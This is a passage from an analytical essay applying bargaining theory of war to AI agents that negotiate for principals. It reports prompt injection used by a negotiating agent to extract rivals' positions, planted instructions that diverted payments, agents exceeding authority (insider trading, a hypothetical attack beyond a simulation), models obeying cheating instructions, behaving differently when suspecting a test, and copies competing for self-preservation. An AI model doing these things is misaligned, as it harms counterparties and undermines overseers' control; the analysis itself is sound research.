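But two such agents can adopt policies that conflict. B might decide to resist every threat, whatever the consequences, because A has no reason to threaten an agent that never gives in. If A expects B to adapt to its policy and B expects A to adapt, A makes its demand, B resists, and A attacks. Each might have done better to give way, but the theory doesn't determine which of them should. More careful reasoning about the last step of the game wouldn't prevent this kind of miscoordination.

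*A high-level model of AI bargaining* treats the decision to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment and doesn't assume that agents will converge on one decision theory. This is a sensible way to keep such agents within a bargaining model. But even an outsider who knew A's payoffs exactly would still need to know A's decision theory to predict whether it would attack.

### Why a better fit could mean more war

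Agents that reason backward reliably should have fewer crises over bluffs, because they won't make threats that their rivals know to be empty. But they may also lose forms of peace that depend on not looking too far ahead, because an agent that doesn't think about the final period has no reason to attack before it. Claude Sonnet kept the peace in every baseline game but in none with a known limit. Agents that seem peaceful in open-ended tests could therefore behave very differently when they know the end is coming, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's simulated crises.

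AI agents may often know when a relationship will end. An agreement could have an expiry date, or an agent could know when its developer plans to replace it.

Agents that reason backward could keep the peace in a game with an uncertain end, even if it is much shorter on average than one with a known end. Take the version of Chupilkin's game in which the outcomes are worth 3, 1, −1 and −3. With exactly ten periods, rational agents attack immediately. Suppose instead that after each peaceful period there is a fixed chance of another one. If that chance is above two-thirds, lasting peace is worth more on average than the 3 an agent would get by attacking a peaceful opponent. At two-thirds, the game lasts only three periods on average.

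## Divided states and delegated AI agents

Most of the calculations so far assume that whoever chooses war also suffers the losses. This has often been untrue of governments. It could also be untrue of AI agents, because an agent that negotiates for someone else doesn't bear the losses if talks fail.

### Leaders with more to gain than to lose

Suppose that A's leader in the running example values the stake as the country does but bears only one fifth of A's war costs. War is then worth 60 − 2 = 58 to the leader, compared with 50 to the country. B will still concede up to 75, so the bargaining range narrows from 25 to 17. If B's leader also bears only a fifth of B's costs, B's minimum rises from 25 to 37, and the two leaders can agree only on a share for A between 58 and 63.

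Shielding a leader from the costs of war can't by itself eliminate the bargaining range. Even if A's leader bore none of the costs, war would be worth 60 to them, less than the 75 B would concede. A leader who bears a fifth of the costs rejects every offer B would make only if war also brings them a private gain, such as popularity, worth more than 17.

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* considers leaders who also escape part of what their country loses in a defeat. It defines a leader's political bias as their share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country has at risk. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1. A leader who would get a tenth of the gains but holds only a twentieth of the wealth at risk has a bias of 2.

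In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning. War costs each side 10, and the loser also gives the winner 40. On average, a country gains 20 from war (0.5 × 40) and loses 30 (10 + 0.5 × 40), so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with bias k accepts peace only for a payment of at least 20 − 30/k, which is 5 if k is 2 and 10 if k is 3. If k is above 3, the leader wants more than an unbiased rival will pay, so no deal is possible.

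A cautious leader can make up for a hawkish one. If the parties can rely on each other's promises, a deal always exists when their leaders' biases multiply to 1 or less. For example, one leader might have a bias of 2 and the other, who would lose office after a defeat, a bias of 1/2. Two unbiased leaders can therefore always avoid war if they can rely on each other's promises. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this is why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that their leaders are less biased than dictators.

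If promises aren't binding, a larger payment can be worse than a smaller one. In another of their examples, a payment of 10 raises a biased rival's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, so the rival takes the money and attacks. A payment of 8 hardly changes that chance, and the rival keeps the peace.

### The parties behind an AI agent

An AI agent looks more like a unitary actor than a government does, because one program reads the offers and replies to them. But several parties affect its decisions, and they may have different interests in a dispute.

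| Party | What it controls | Why it might want something different |
|---|---|---|
| User | The agent's goal and instructions | It receives the gains and most of the losses |
| Deploying company | The agent's tools, standing instructions and price | It may earn a share of the winnings or a fee for each deal |
| Developer | The model's training | A war could ruin its reputation, but a user's victory earns it little |
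| Model | The choice itself | Its training may have given it tendencies that conflict with its instructions |
| Copies of the model | The same kind of choice elsewhere | They may have other information or work for a rival |
| Sub-agents | Parts of the task | They may save effort or hide mistakes |

How much the user's judgment still matters depends on the agent's role. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes an advisor, which makes proposals for the user to accept or reject, from a coach, which criticizes the user's proposals, and a delegate, which decides while the user watches. A delegate leaves the most room for the other parties to influence the outcome.

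Fees alone could create a political bias. Suppose a company runs an agent for a client, takes a fifth of whatever the agent wins and covers a twentieth of what the client loses. The company then has a bias of 4, and in Jackson and Morelli's first example no deal is possible with a bias that high. A developer that would suffer from a war but get none of the gains has a bias of 0 and would want the agent to be extremely cautious.

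An AI agent can put its developer's wishes ahead of its user's. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson in which models shopped online under conflicting objectives. Models that adhered more closely to their earlier training could override what the user wanted.

An agent's provider may also cut corners that the client can't see. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that a provider who charges by the token (a small unit of text) has an incentive to make the agent wordy or to secretly use a cheaper model. The client could instead pay the provider a share of the result's value. If a better model costs the provider 2 more and raises the expected value by 10, the provider will use it only if its share is above 20%. In a crisis, a client who paid a smaller share might get a model that can't distinguish a determined rival from a bluffing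 one.

### Would AI agents have fewer internal conflicts?

An AI agent that creates a sub-agent has more control over it than a president has over a general. It can write the sub-agent's instructions, test it in a simulated environment, read its records and delete it. Copies of the same model also start with the same training, so they should have less to disagree about than rival ministries. If they all have the same goal for the world, it doesn't matter which copy achieves it.

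However, even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, need not be a single agent. It might consist of many parts that work in different places and control different resources. If the part that decides on war gets most of the gains while other parts suffer most of the damage, it is in the same position as a biased leader.

Identical copies can come into conflict too. If each copy wants to keep itself running, their goals conflict when there is too little computing power for all of them. Even a single model's preferences vary with context, and copies receive different instructions and information. For example, one copy might negotiate for A and another for B.

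Some evidence suggests that models don't automatically trust each other. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* also describes a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models hired other language models and chose how to pay them. The hiring models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust. But the models had separate roles and interests, so the experiment doesn't show how copies with a shared goal would behave.

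The argument for fewer internal conflicts therefore seems strongest for a small group of sub-agents that work for one user and share a goal. It is much weaker for a large system that serves many users, because better control over sub-agents doesn't make the users agree.

### Appointing a hawk on purpose

A principal may also want an agent whose preferences differ from its own. Thomas Schelling described two ways such an agent can help in bargaining. The agent may have instructions that it visibly can't change, or its own reasons to stand firm. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more credibly than a driver can, because it has to protect its reputation for future accidents.

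In the running example, suppose the agents always settle in the middle of the bargaining range. If both agents share their principals' preferences, the range for A's share is 50 to 75, and A gets 62.5. Now suppose each principal can choose between such an agent and a hawkish one that insists on 15 more. The table shows what the principals get.

| | B's agent shares B's preferences | B's agent is hawkish |
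|---|---|---|
| **A's agent shares A's preferences** | A 62.5, B 37.5 | A 55, B 45 |
| **A's agent is hawkish** | A 70, B 30 | War: A 50, B 25 |

A principal does better with a hawkish agent if the other side's agent isn't hawkish, and worse if it is. If the principals choose at the same time, one equilibrium is for each to appoint a hawk with probability 0.6. War then happens 36% of the time, although neither principal wants it and both know all the numbers.

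Jackson and Morelli find a similar pattern when citizens choose their leaders. Their model always has an equilibrium that avoids war, in which at least one country has a hawkish leader. But a country may knowingly risk war if it has to choose a leader before it knows how much the winner would gain.

Suppose the loser of a war in their first example will have to give up either 40 or 60. Against an unbiased rival, a leader with a bias of 3 gets a payment of 10 if the loss would be 40, but goes to war if it would be 60. A leader with a bias of 2 keeps the peace either way and gets 5 if the loss would be 40 or 10 if it would be 60. Citizens do better on average under the leader with a bias of 3 if the chance that the loss would be 40 is above 80%.

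*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) showed that companies can use managers' pay in the same way. Suppose two firms in this model make the same product for 30 a unit and sell it at a price of 60 minus their total output. If both managers maximize profit, each firm earns 100. If only one owner rewards its manager partly for sales, that manager produces more and the rival produces less. With the best such contract, that owner's firm earns 112.5 and the rival earns 56.25. If both owners do this, each firm earns only 72.

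But a principal doesn't always gain from an aggressive agent. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms with different products compete by setting prices, owners want managers who keep prices high, because this encourages rivals to raise theirs. In a crisis, too, the value of a hawkish agent depends on whether the other side responds to toughness by giving way.

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They model the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve, and show that the game's equilibria can be bad for everyone. They propose using mediators to give the designers better incentives.

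### Settings that are easy to change or hard to see

Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts and that owners rarely change them. Both assumptions may fail for AI agents, because users can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds and keep them secret.

Suppose B can see that A's agent is set to reject any offer below 65, but A can change this setting at any time. B offers 55. If A leaves the setting alone, the agent goes to war, which is worth only 50 to A, so A changes the setting and accepts. Because B can foresee this, the hawkish setting gains A nothing. It would work only if A couldn't change it in time, for example because the agent would attack within milliseconds of refusing the offer.

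The danger is greater if B can't see the setting. Suppose B makes one final offer to A's agent, which accepts 50 if it shares A's preferences but accepts only 65 or more if it is hawkish. If h is the probability that the agent is hawkish, offering 50 is worth 50(1 − h) + 25h to B, and offering 65 is worth 35. B therefore offers 50 unless h is above 0.6. A hawkish agent refuses that offer and war follows. A still gets 50, but B gets 25 instead of the 50 it would have kept in a deal.

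So AI agents make it easier to appoint a hawk, but not necessarily to benefit from one. A would have to show B the agent's settings, and that those settings are in use and will stay in place.

The other side may not know it is dealing with an AI. In the experiments reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated about 41% of their decisions to a language model when others couldn't tell, and they expected others to do the same. Payoffs were no lower than when participants knew they were dealing with a person, so secrecy isn't always harmful.

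### What people ask machines to do

Delegation can restrain people who might otherwise escalate in anger. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people behave more fairly in bargaining games when they act through an agent they programmed beforehand. The program commits them to a course of action, so they can't react emotionally to what others do during the game.

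But the same survey reports other studies in which delegation made people more selfish or dishonest. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people tended to choose the human agents who would give the least to someone else on their behalf.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on delegation and cheating. In one task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell when they delegated the reporting to a machine, and fell most when they could give vague instructions.

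| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By giving the machine exact rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without asking for it. A leader might similarly tell an agent to put security above everything else, without mentioning an attack.

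In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for humans and AI models. Human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 60% of these instructions in a tax task and 95% in the die task. The most effective way to make models refuse was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions.

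Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have replaced, and lying for a few cents is very different from starting a war. Still, the results suggest that an agent can fit the theory better without being more peaceful. An agent that does whatever its principal wants makes the two more like a unitary actor, but it also removes the check that subordinates provide when they refuse.

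### AI agents that negotiate for clients

An obedient agent can still represent its principal badly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that the training of general-purpose assistants doesn't match what negotiation requires. A negotiator has to withhold some information, know the worst deal its principal would accept, and be willing to walk away.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's honest and useful answer to the other side may put its principal at a strategic disadvantage. In the private-information example, suppose A is about to make the safe offer of 35. If B's agent truthfully reveals that war would cost B 25, A can offer 15 instead. The paper therefore defines loyalty as protecting the principal's private information and resisting manipulation by the other side.

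An agent that is too eager to agree makes war less likely but gets its principal a worse deal. Principals will probably want to train this tendency out, and tougher agents on both sides would leave a narrower range of deals that both would accept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' play with the best play that theory predicts. This comparison can distinguish an agent that gives value to the other side from one that destroys value through delay.

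Differences between people still matter when AI agents negotiate for them. In *Agentic Interactions*, negotiation outcomes varied with the gender and personality of the people who had instructed the agents, although the agents had no access to this information. People also differed in how well they could make an agent pursue their goals. B may therefore learn something about A's agent by studying the person who instructed it, but a badly written instruction could also start a war that A didn't want.

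### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents may also break rules without being told to. Köbis and colleagues, for example, cite research showing that language-model agents may engage in insider trading while pursuing profit. They also mention profit-maximizing ride-sharing algorithms that urged drivers to relocate to push up fares artificially.

These examples suggest that agents can have slack, meaning room to act against their principal's wishes, although a principal who cares only about profit might not object to what the agents did. Slack could do far more harm in a crisis. Suppose A tells its agents to rehearse an attack on B in a simulation, and some of them attack B's real computers because that gives a better result. A then suffers the consequences of a conflict it didn't want. A's agents aren't a single unit either, since the others stayed within the simulation.

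This doesn't contradict the finding that models obey dishonest instructions more often than people do, because an agent can obey one party while disobeying another. If an agent pursues a user's goal by a method its developer has forbidden, the user may think it is being loyal, but the developer may consider it a loss of control.

Slack makes agreements less reliable but doesn't remove the bargaining range. Suppose A and B agree on 62.5 for A and 37.5 for B, and there is a 10% chance that A's agents will attack anyway and start a war with the usual odds and costs. The agreement is then worth 0.9 × 62.5 + 0.1 × 50 = 61.25 to A and 0.9 × 37.5 + 0.1 × 25 = 36.25 to B. Both still prefer it to certain war, which is worth 50 to A and 25 to B.

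They could reduce this risk by treating an unauthorized attack as an accident, with A paying for the damage. But then A would have an incentive to order an attack and blame its agents. Even with access to A's instructions, it might be impossible to tell whether A intended the attack, because A could have given the agents a vague goal and let them work out that the goal required one.

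## Training quirks as a new source of failed bargains

An AI agent can be loyal to its principal and still fail to reach a deal because of a training quirk. A training quirk is a stable behavior that results from training and that neither the system's designers nor a rational-choice model would predict. People bring odd habits to negotiations too, but training could produce habits that are rare or unknown in people, and developers can copy an agent with such a habit thousands of times.

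The evidence for these quirks is uneven. Experimenters have seen agents clash over fairness, accept offers too quickly and give away secrets on command, though only in simple games and simulated markets. For bargaining, it is mostly conjecture that agents might learn spite, mistake a real crisis for a test, or turn hostile after unrelated training.

### Incompatible standards of fairness

Suppose A's agent learned that a fair deal divides the gains from peace equally, while B's agent learned that a fair deal divides the stake itself equally. In the running example, the stake is worth 100, and war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B, so peace saves 25. A's agent therefore asks for 62.5, and B's agent asks for 50. Each demand would leave the other side no worse off than war would, but together they come to 112.5, which is more than the stake. If neither agent will accept less than it considers fair,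 they fight.

If the agents swapped standards, A would ask for 50 and B for 37.5, leaving 12.5 unclaimed. So different standards cause a war only when each agent's own standard gives it more than the other agent's would.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that agents from separate developers could easily end up in this position. An agent might refuse unfair offers because it imitates people who do, or because refusing protected it from exploitation during training. Failed deals usually lower an agent's reward in training, so it learns to reach agreement with its training partners, but it may still fail to do so with an agent trained elsewhere.

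Even two standards from the same mathematical theory can conflict. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the example of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over war. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Both give A 62.5 in the running example. But if B is risk-averse, with r = 0.5 in the earlier formula, the Nash solution gives A 75 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 74.5. Most negotiators would ignore a difference of about half a point, but two completely rigid agents would fight over it.

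*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reports a clash of this kind between simulated agents that collect coins on a grid. Some coins count only if both agents step on them together, and one agent gains more from these than the other. Each agent can also take certain coins alone. Some agents aimed for the highest combined reward, which meant taking only the shared coins. Others also valued equality, so they let the agent that gained less take some coins alone. All the agents punished partners that seemed to be cheating.

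The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the table, 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 is a complete breakdown.

| Standards of the two agents | Score |
|---|---|
| Both maximize the combined reward | 0.82 |
| Both also value equality | 0.95 |
| Different standards | 0.12 |
| Different standards, with the roles swapped | 0.92 |

The last two rows presumably differ for the same reason that demands of 62.5 and 50 clash but demands of 50 and 37.5 don't. Some agents also mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. In a simpler game, where nobody had told the agents what was fair, separate runs of the same training program led to different divisions. A single developer could therefore produce incompatible agents by chance. The agents were small neural networks that knew each other's rewards exactly,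 so their scores are a poor guide to how often language models would clash.

Agents that could switch between the two standards did much better. Making one agent in the worst pair flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on the agent. But a flexible agent follows the standard of a partner that won't switch. In the running example, a flexible A would get 50 instead of 62.5, so each developer would prefer the other side's agent to be the flexible one.

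People have a milder version of this problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites findings that Western students offer 42% to 48% on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Human negotiators at least share an evolutionary history. AI agents might have less in common, or more if they all learn from the same writing.

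More intelligence might not help, because choosing between standards is itself a bargaining problem. A and B could toss a coin to decide whose standard to use, which would be worth 56.25 to A and 43.75 to B on average. But B might think the coin should be weighted toward the weaker side to be fair, and they would have to settle that too.

Training can also leave agents with incompatible beliefs. An agent whose training partners usually bluffed may dismiss a threat that the other side considers obviously serious, even if both agents learned correctly from the partners they met.

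### Spite from rewarding relative performance

A spiteful agent values a rival's loss for its own sake. Suppose each side subtracts k times the other's payoff from its own. A values a share x at x − k(100 − x) and war at 50 − 25k, so it accepts no less than (50 + 75k)/(1 + k). By the same reasoning, B concedes at most (75 + 50k)/(1 + k). The width of the bargaining range is therefore (cA + cB)(1 − k)/(1 + k), which falls from 25 without spite to about 8 when k is 0.5 and to zero when k is 1.

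| k | Range for A's share if both are spiteful | Range if only A is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 75 | 50 to 75 |
| 0.5 | 58.3 to 66.7 | 58.3 to 75 |
| 1 | Only 62.5, which is no better than war | 62.5 to 75 |

Selecting agents for relative performance, which Clifton warns about, rewards spite, because an agent that gives up 5 points to make its only opponent lose 10 increases its lead. A developer who rewards the difference between two agents' scores has in effect set k to 1. Such rewards are normal in games with a winner and a loser, and Baumann notes that most of the headline results in multi-agent AI have come from these games.

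The danger is smaller in larger groups. If a developer compares each agent with the average of ten others, harming one rival improves an agent's relative score by only a tenth of the harm. Here k is 0.1, which leaves a range of about 20.

The main support for this idea is an analogy with biological evolution, which theorists have shown can favor spite and aggression toward outsiders. But an agent trained to win at chess might not be spiteful toward its counterpart in a trade dispute. Clifton thinks complete spite is unlikely but warns that weaker forms would make other causes of war more dangerous. Developers could test for spite by letting an agent give up some of its own payoff to reduce another agent's.

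They might not want to remove it, though. If only A is spiteful, the range never disappears, because B will still concede up to 75. If the two sides settle in the middle of that range, a k of 1 raises A's share from 62.5 to 68.75.

Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept any settlement except the one they prefer. Two such agents that prefer different settlements would act as if they had committed to incompatible demands, although neither had chosen to.

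### Agreeableness and forced disclosures

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to please whoever it is talking to. In a negotiation, such a model might concede too much or reveal what it should keep secret.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations over sales, leases and job offers. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often but got less from them. When the agents could trade off several issues, the extra deals more than made up for the smaller gains. Dominant agents got more from each deal.

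The agent with the best all-round results reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, but still failed about one time in five. The warmth in this experiment came from instructions, so the results are better evidence of what agreeableness does than of how much agreeableness training produces.

An overly agreeable agent can even cause a war if it concedes more than its principal can accept. If A expects to get 50 by fighting and its agent agrees to a share of 45, A would rather fight than honor the deal.

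The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used a trick that probably wouldn't work on people. It used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. When an opponent then offered terms worse than its revealed position, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept them. Opposing agents rated it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction.

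A forced disclosure can prevent a war, but it may hurt the side that makes it. In the private-information example, A risks the low offer when the chance that B has the high cost is 0.6. If A can make B's agent reveal the cost, A offers exactly what B needs and avoids war. B still gets 23 on average, and A gains 6. If the chance of the high cost were only 0.4, A would make the safe offer of 35 without the disclosure, and the disclosure would cut B's average payoff from 35 to 27.

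In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found another exploitable habit in a simulated market. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, and businesses' agents made offers. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

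An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so this is stronger evidence of a habit than of a loss. But having more options did hurt customers. When a search in the restaurant market returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A rational agent could have ignored the extra options. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

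In a crisis, a rival could exploit this habit by quickly demanding 75 from B's agent. If each side knew the other's agent tended to accept the first offer it received, both would have a reason to rush out demands they hadn't thought through. This is only an extrapolation from a market with invented businesses, where agents had no chance to learn from earlier deals.

The businesses could also plant false instructions in their descriptions, such as a warning not to contact competitors because the FBI was investigating them. These attacks often made GPT-4o and two small open models send all their payments to the dishonest business, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. An outsider that wanted a war might use the same method to convince A's agent that B was about to attack.

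### Mistaking a crisis for a test

AI agents do much of their learning in simulated situations, and developers test them in many more. An agent that has faced a thousand invented crises and no real one has good reason to suspect that the next is invented too. Soldiers also sometimes mistake a real alarm for a drill, but drills make up a smaller share of their experience. Language models have sometimes written in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, but how that suspicion would affect a real negotiation is conjecture.

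Suspecting that a crisis isn't real wouldn't by itself make a rational agent reckless. If the agent cares only about the real world, its choice matters only if the crisis is real, so it should act as though it is.

The danger comes from agents that want to do well in tests. Suppose a test would reward an agent for the share it wins, with no penalty for damage. If A and B each assign probability t to being in such a test, they give the costs of war only 1 − t of their usual weight, and the bargaining range narrows from 25 to 25(1 − t). If they instead expect a test to reward restraint, suspecting a test makes them more peaceful, and they might become more aggressive once they are sure that a crisis is real.

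Suspicion can also make signals useless. In the private-information example, suppose a low-cost B mobilizes its troops, which a high-cost B would never do. A should then offer 35. But if A thinks there is more than about a 71% chance that a test designer scripted the mobilization regardless of B's costs, it still puts the chance that B's cost is high above 3/7. A therefore offers 15, and B fights.

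### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated conversations. For example, researchers have found that some models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also become hostile toward people when discussing other subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Learning to write insecure code doesn't usually have this effect on people.

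A similar change could make a negotiation fail, though this is conjecture. Suppose A's developer retrains its agent to get lower prices from suppliers, and the training also makes it spiteful, with a k of 0.5. The smallest offer it will accept from B rises from 50 to 58.3. B has seen the agent accept 55 many times, so it offers 55 again. The agent now refuses, and the two go to war.

Neither A nor its developer knows about the change, so A couldn't have warned B. The usual remedy for private information, giving a party a reason to reveal what it knows, would therefore fail. Retesting the agent after every round of training might work, if the tests covered bargaining as well as the task it was trained for.

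### The same error in many copies

If one human adviser misjudges a rival, another with different experience may notice. Copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose five advisers each judge correctly 70% of the time. The majority is right 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if the advisers are copies that always err together.

Shared errors can also make war less likely. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of starting a war by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If they always err together, the chance falls to 1%, but then all 100 attack at once and none can restrain the others.

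When both sides use the same model, the effect depends on what the model gets wrong. If it overrates tanks, A's and B's agents make the same mistake about who would win, so they still agree about the odds. If it overrates whichever side it works for by 13 percentage points, the two agents' estimates of their own sides' chances add up to 126%, which is just enough to eliminate the bargaining range.

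The experiments provide some evidence of shared weaknesses. Every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, which may be why a single injection trick worked so well. Using models from different companies might not solve the problem, since Bansal and colleagues found a strong preference for the first offer in every model they tested. But similarity can also be useful, and Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents would be more compatible if their developers all adopted the same bargaining software.

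### Would competition and further training remove the quirks?

One might reply that quirks are harmful, so developers will find and remove them. Some evidence supports this. In Bansal and colleagues' market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were much harder to manipulate than GPT-4o, and a business's position in the search results had little effect on either of them. Center on Long-Term Risk describes how trial and error could also make agents' standards of fairness more compatible. If two companies' early agents keep failing to agree, each company can adjust its agent until they reach agreements. Tournaments between different companies' agents could reveal these failures before release.

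But competition removes the habits that hurt an agent's owner, and these are not always the habits that cause wars. Agreeableness might disappear early because it costs the owner money, even though it helps keep the peace. Spite and rigid standards of fairness might last longer because they can win concessions from a more flexible rival.

As with inconsistent preferences about war, developers would get little feedback from real crises. To be 95% confident that an agent starts an unnecessary war in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crises, they would have to watch it handle about 3,000 crises without starting one. They could simulate that many, but the results would mean little if the agent behaved differently when it suspected a test.

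The reply therefore seems right about habits that show up in everyday trade, such as accepting the first offer or obeying planted commands. It is much weaker for quirks that appear only when the stakes are very high or the opponent is unfamiliar.

### Can the theory treat quirks as unusual preferences?

Spite fits easily into the bargaining theory, because anyone who knows k can calculate the bargaining range. The theory can also describe rigid standards of fairness as preferences. If A's agent would rather fight than take less than 62.5 and B's would rather fight than take less than 50, the range is empty.

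This description could be misleading, though. If the agents really prefer war to every available deal, war isn't inefficient for them by Clifton's definition, and only their principals lose. If each insists on its standard because it expects the other to give way, both would prefer a deal, and the war results from miscoordination. Letting the agents learn more about each other could prevent a war caused by miscoordination, but not one that both agents prefer.

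An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is an unusual belief, not an unusual preference. The theory can represent this suspicion as uncertainty about payoffs, but two agents with different suspicions no longer have the shared understanding of the game that Fearon's models require.

Prompt injection is harder to fit into the theory. An agent that reveals its minimum because a message commands it to isn't weighing one outcome against another. We could say that it values obeying the message, but Jackson and Morelli warned that invented payoffs of this kind could rationalize any act. The habit of accepting the first offer may be easier to fit, depending on its cause. If agents are impatient, the theory can treat later offers as worth less to them, but a much better later offer should still change their minds. If they take the first offer however good the later ones are, no plausible degree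 of impatience explains their behavior.

The theory can still describe any single dispute when many copies share an error, but the error can link their disputes. Gartzke compared the outbreak of a particular war to a coin toss. If thousands of agents share a quirk, the tosses are no longer independent, and an event that triggers the quirk in one dispute could start wars in many others at the same time.

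## Private information when agents can be inspected

An AI agent is software, so a rival could in principle copy it, test it and study how it works. A country can't give its rival that kind of access to a general's mind. If AI agents can show each other how strong they are and what they would lose by fighting, private information, the theory's first cause of war, should matter less. But each agent would have to be willing to show this, and the other would have to be able to check it.

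### How silence can reveal weakness

In Fearon's account, talk reveals little because weak and strong parties make the same claims. Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that this changes when the other side can check the claims. In his example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes about the contents but can't lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they assume it is empty. His best choice is therefore to state the exact number.

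This process is called unraveling. To apply it to war, suppose B's chance of winning is 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, each equally likely, and only B knows which. War still costs A 10 and B 15. If B proves its strength, the two sides agree on a share for B equal to its chance of winning, which always lies in the bargaining range. If B stays silent, A offers a share equal to the average chance of winning among the types it expects to stay silent.

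| Types that stay silent | A's offer to a silent B | Type that gains by proving its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, medium and weak | 40 | Strong: gets 60, compared with 45 from war |
| Medium and weak | 30 | Medium: gets 40 instead of 30 |
| Weak | 20 | None |

If B couldn't prove its strength, A would offer 40 and the strong type would fight, so war would happen a third of the time. When proof is possible, the strong type discloses its strength. A then expects a silent B to be medium or weak and lowers its offer, so the medium type discloses too. Only the weak type stays silent, so A can identify it. There is no war, but the weak type gets 20 instead of 40.

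*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) finds the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad. This works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something.

### Why a strong agent might stay silent

The strong type discloses in this example because it gets part of what peace saves. It has less reason to disclose if A makes a single final offer. In the earlier example with hidden costs, a low-cost B that proves its cost gets an offer of 35. If B stays silent, A offers 15 and B fights, which is also worth 35 to B. B gains nothing from disclosure, so even a small cost of proof would keep it silent.

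*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games like this, in which the informed party doesn't benefit when the other side learns everything. It finds that in some equilibria, being able to disclose evidence leaves the informed party worse off than having none to disclose.

A country that proves its strength can also expose a weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the other place, so it won't attack without knowing which is which. If inspectors come to assess the country's army, they will also learn where the weak point is.

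Suppose an attack on the weak point would reduce B's payoff by 20. A strong B that proves its strength then gets 60 − 20 = 40, which is less than the 45 it expects from war, so it stays silent and fights. Unraveling would work again if B could prove its strength without showing the weak point, but DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that this may be difficult for AI agents. An agent that has to share all the parameters of its neural network may reveal flaws that a rival could exploit.

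Silence is also less revealing if some agents can't prove their strength. Suppose each type of B has only a 50% chance of being able to prove its strength. The strong and medium types that can disclose will do so, but a silent B might now be strong and unable to prove it. A therefore offers 35 to a silent B. The weak type gains from A's uncertainty, but a strong B that can't prove its strength fights, so war happens a sixth of the time. This could be common if some developers build agents that others can inspect and some don't.

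Two rivals may both prefer secrecy even if disclosure is free and exposes no weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a model in which two firms compete for a prize. The firm that spends more wins, but neither recovers what it spends. Each firm knows only its own value for the prize, which can be anything from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and they spend a combined average of 33, while the prize is worth an average of 67 to the firm that values it more. An arms race could waste resources similarly.

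### Disclosure in return for a commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent releases information only to a rival that has bound itself not to exploit it. In the example with the weak point, B shows A everything if A commits to give B a share equal to B's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong B gets 60 instead of 45, and A gets 40 instead of the 30 it would expect from fighting a strong B.

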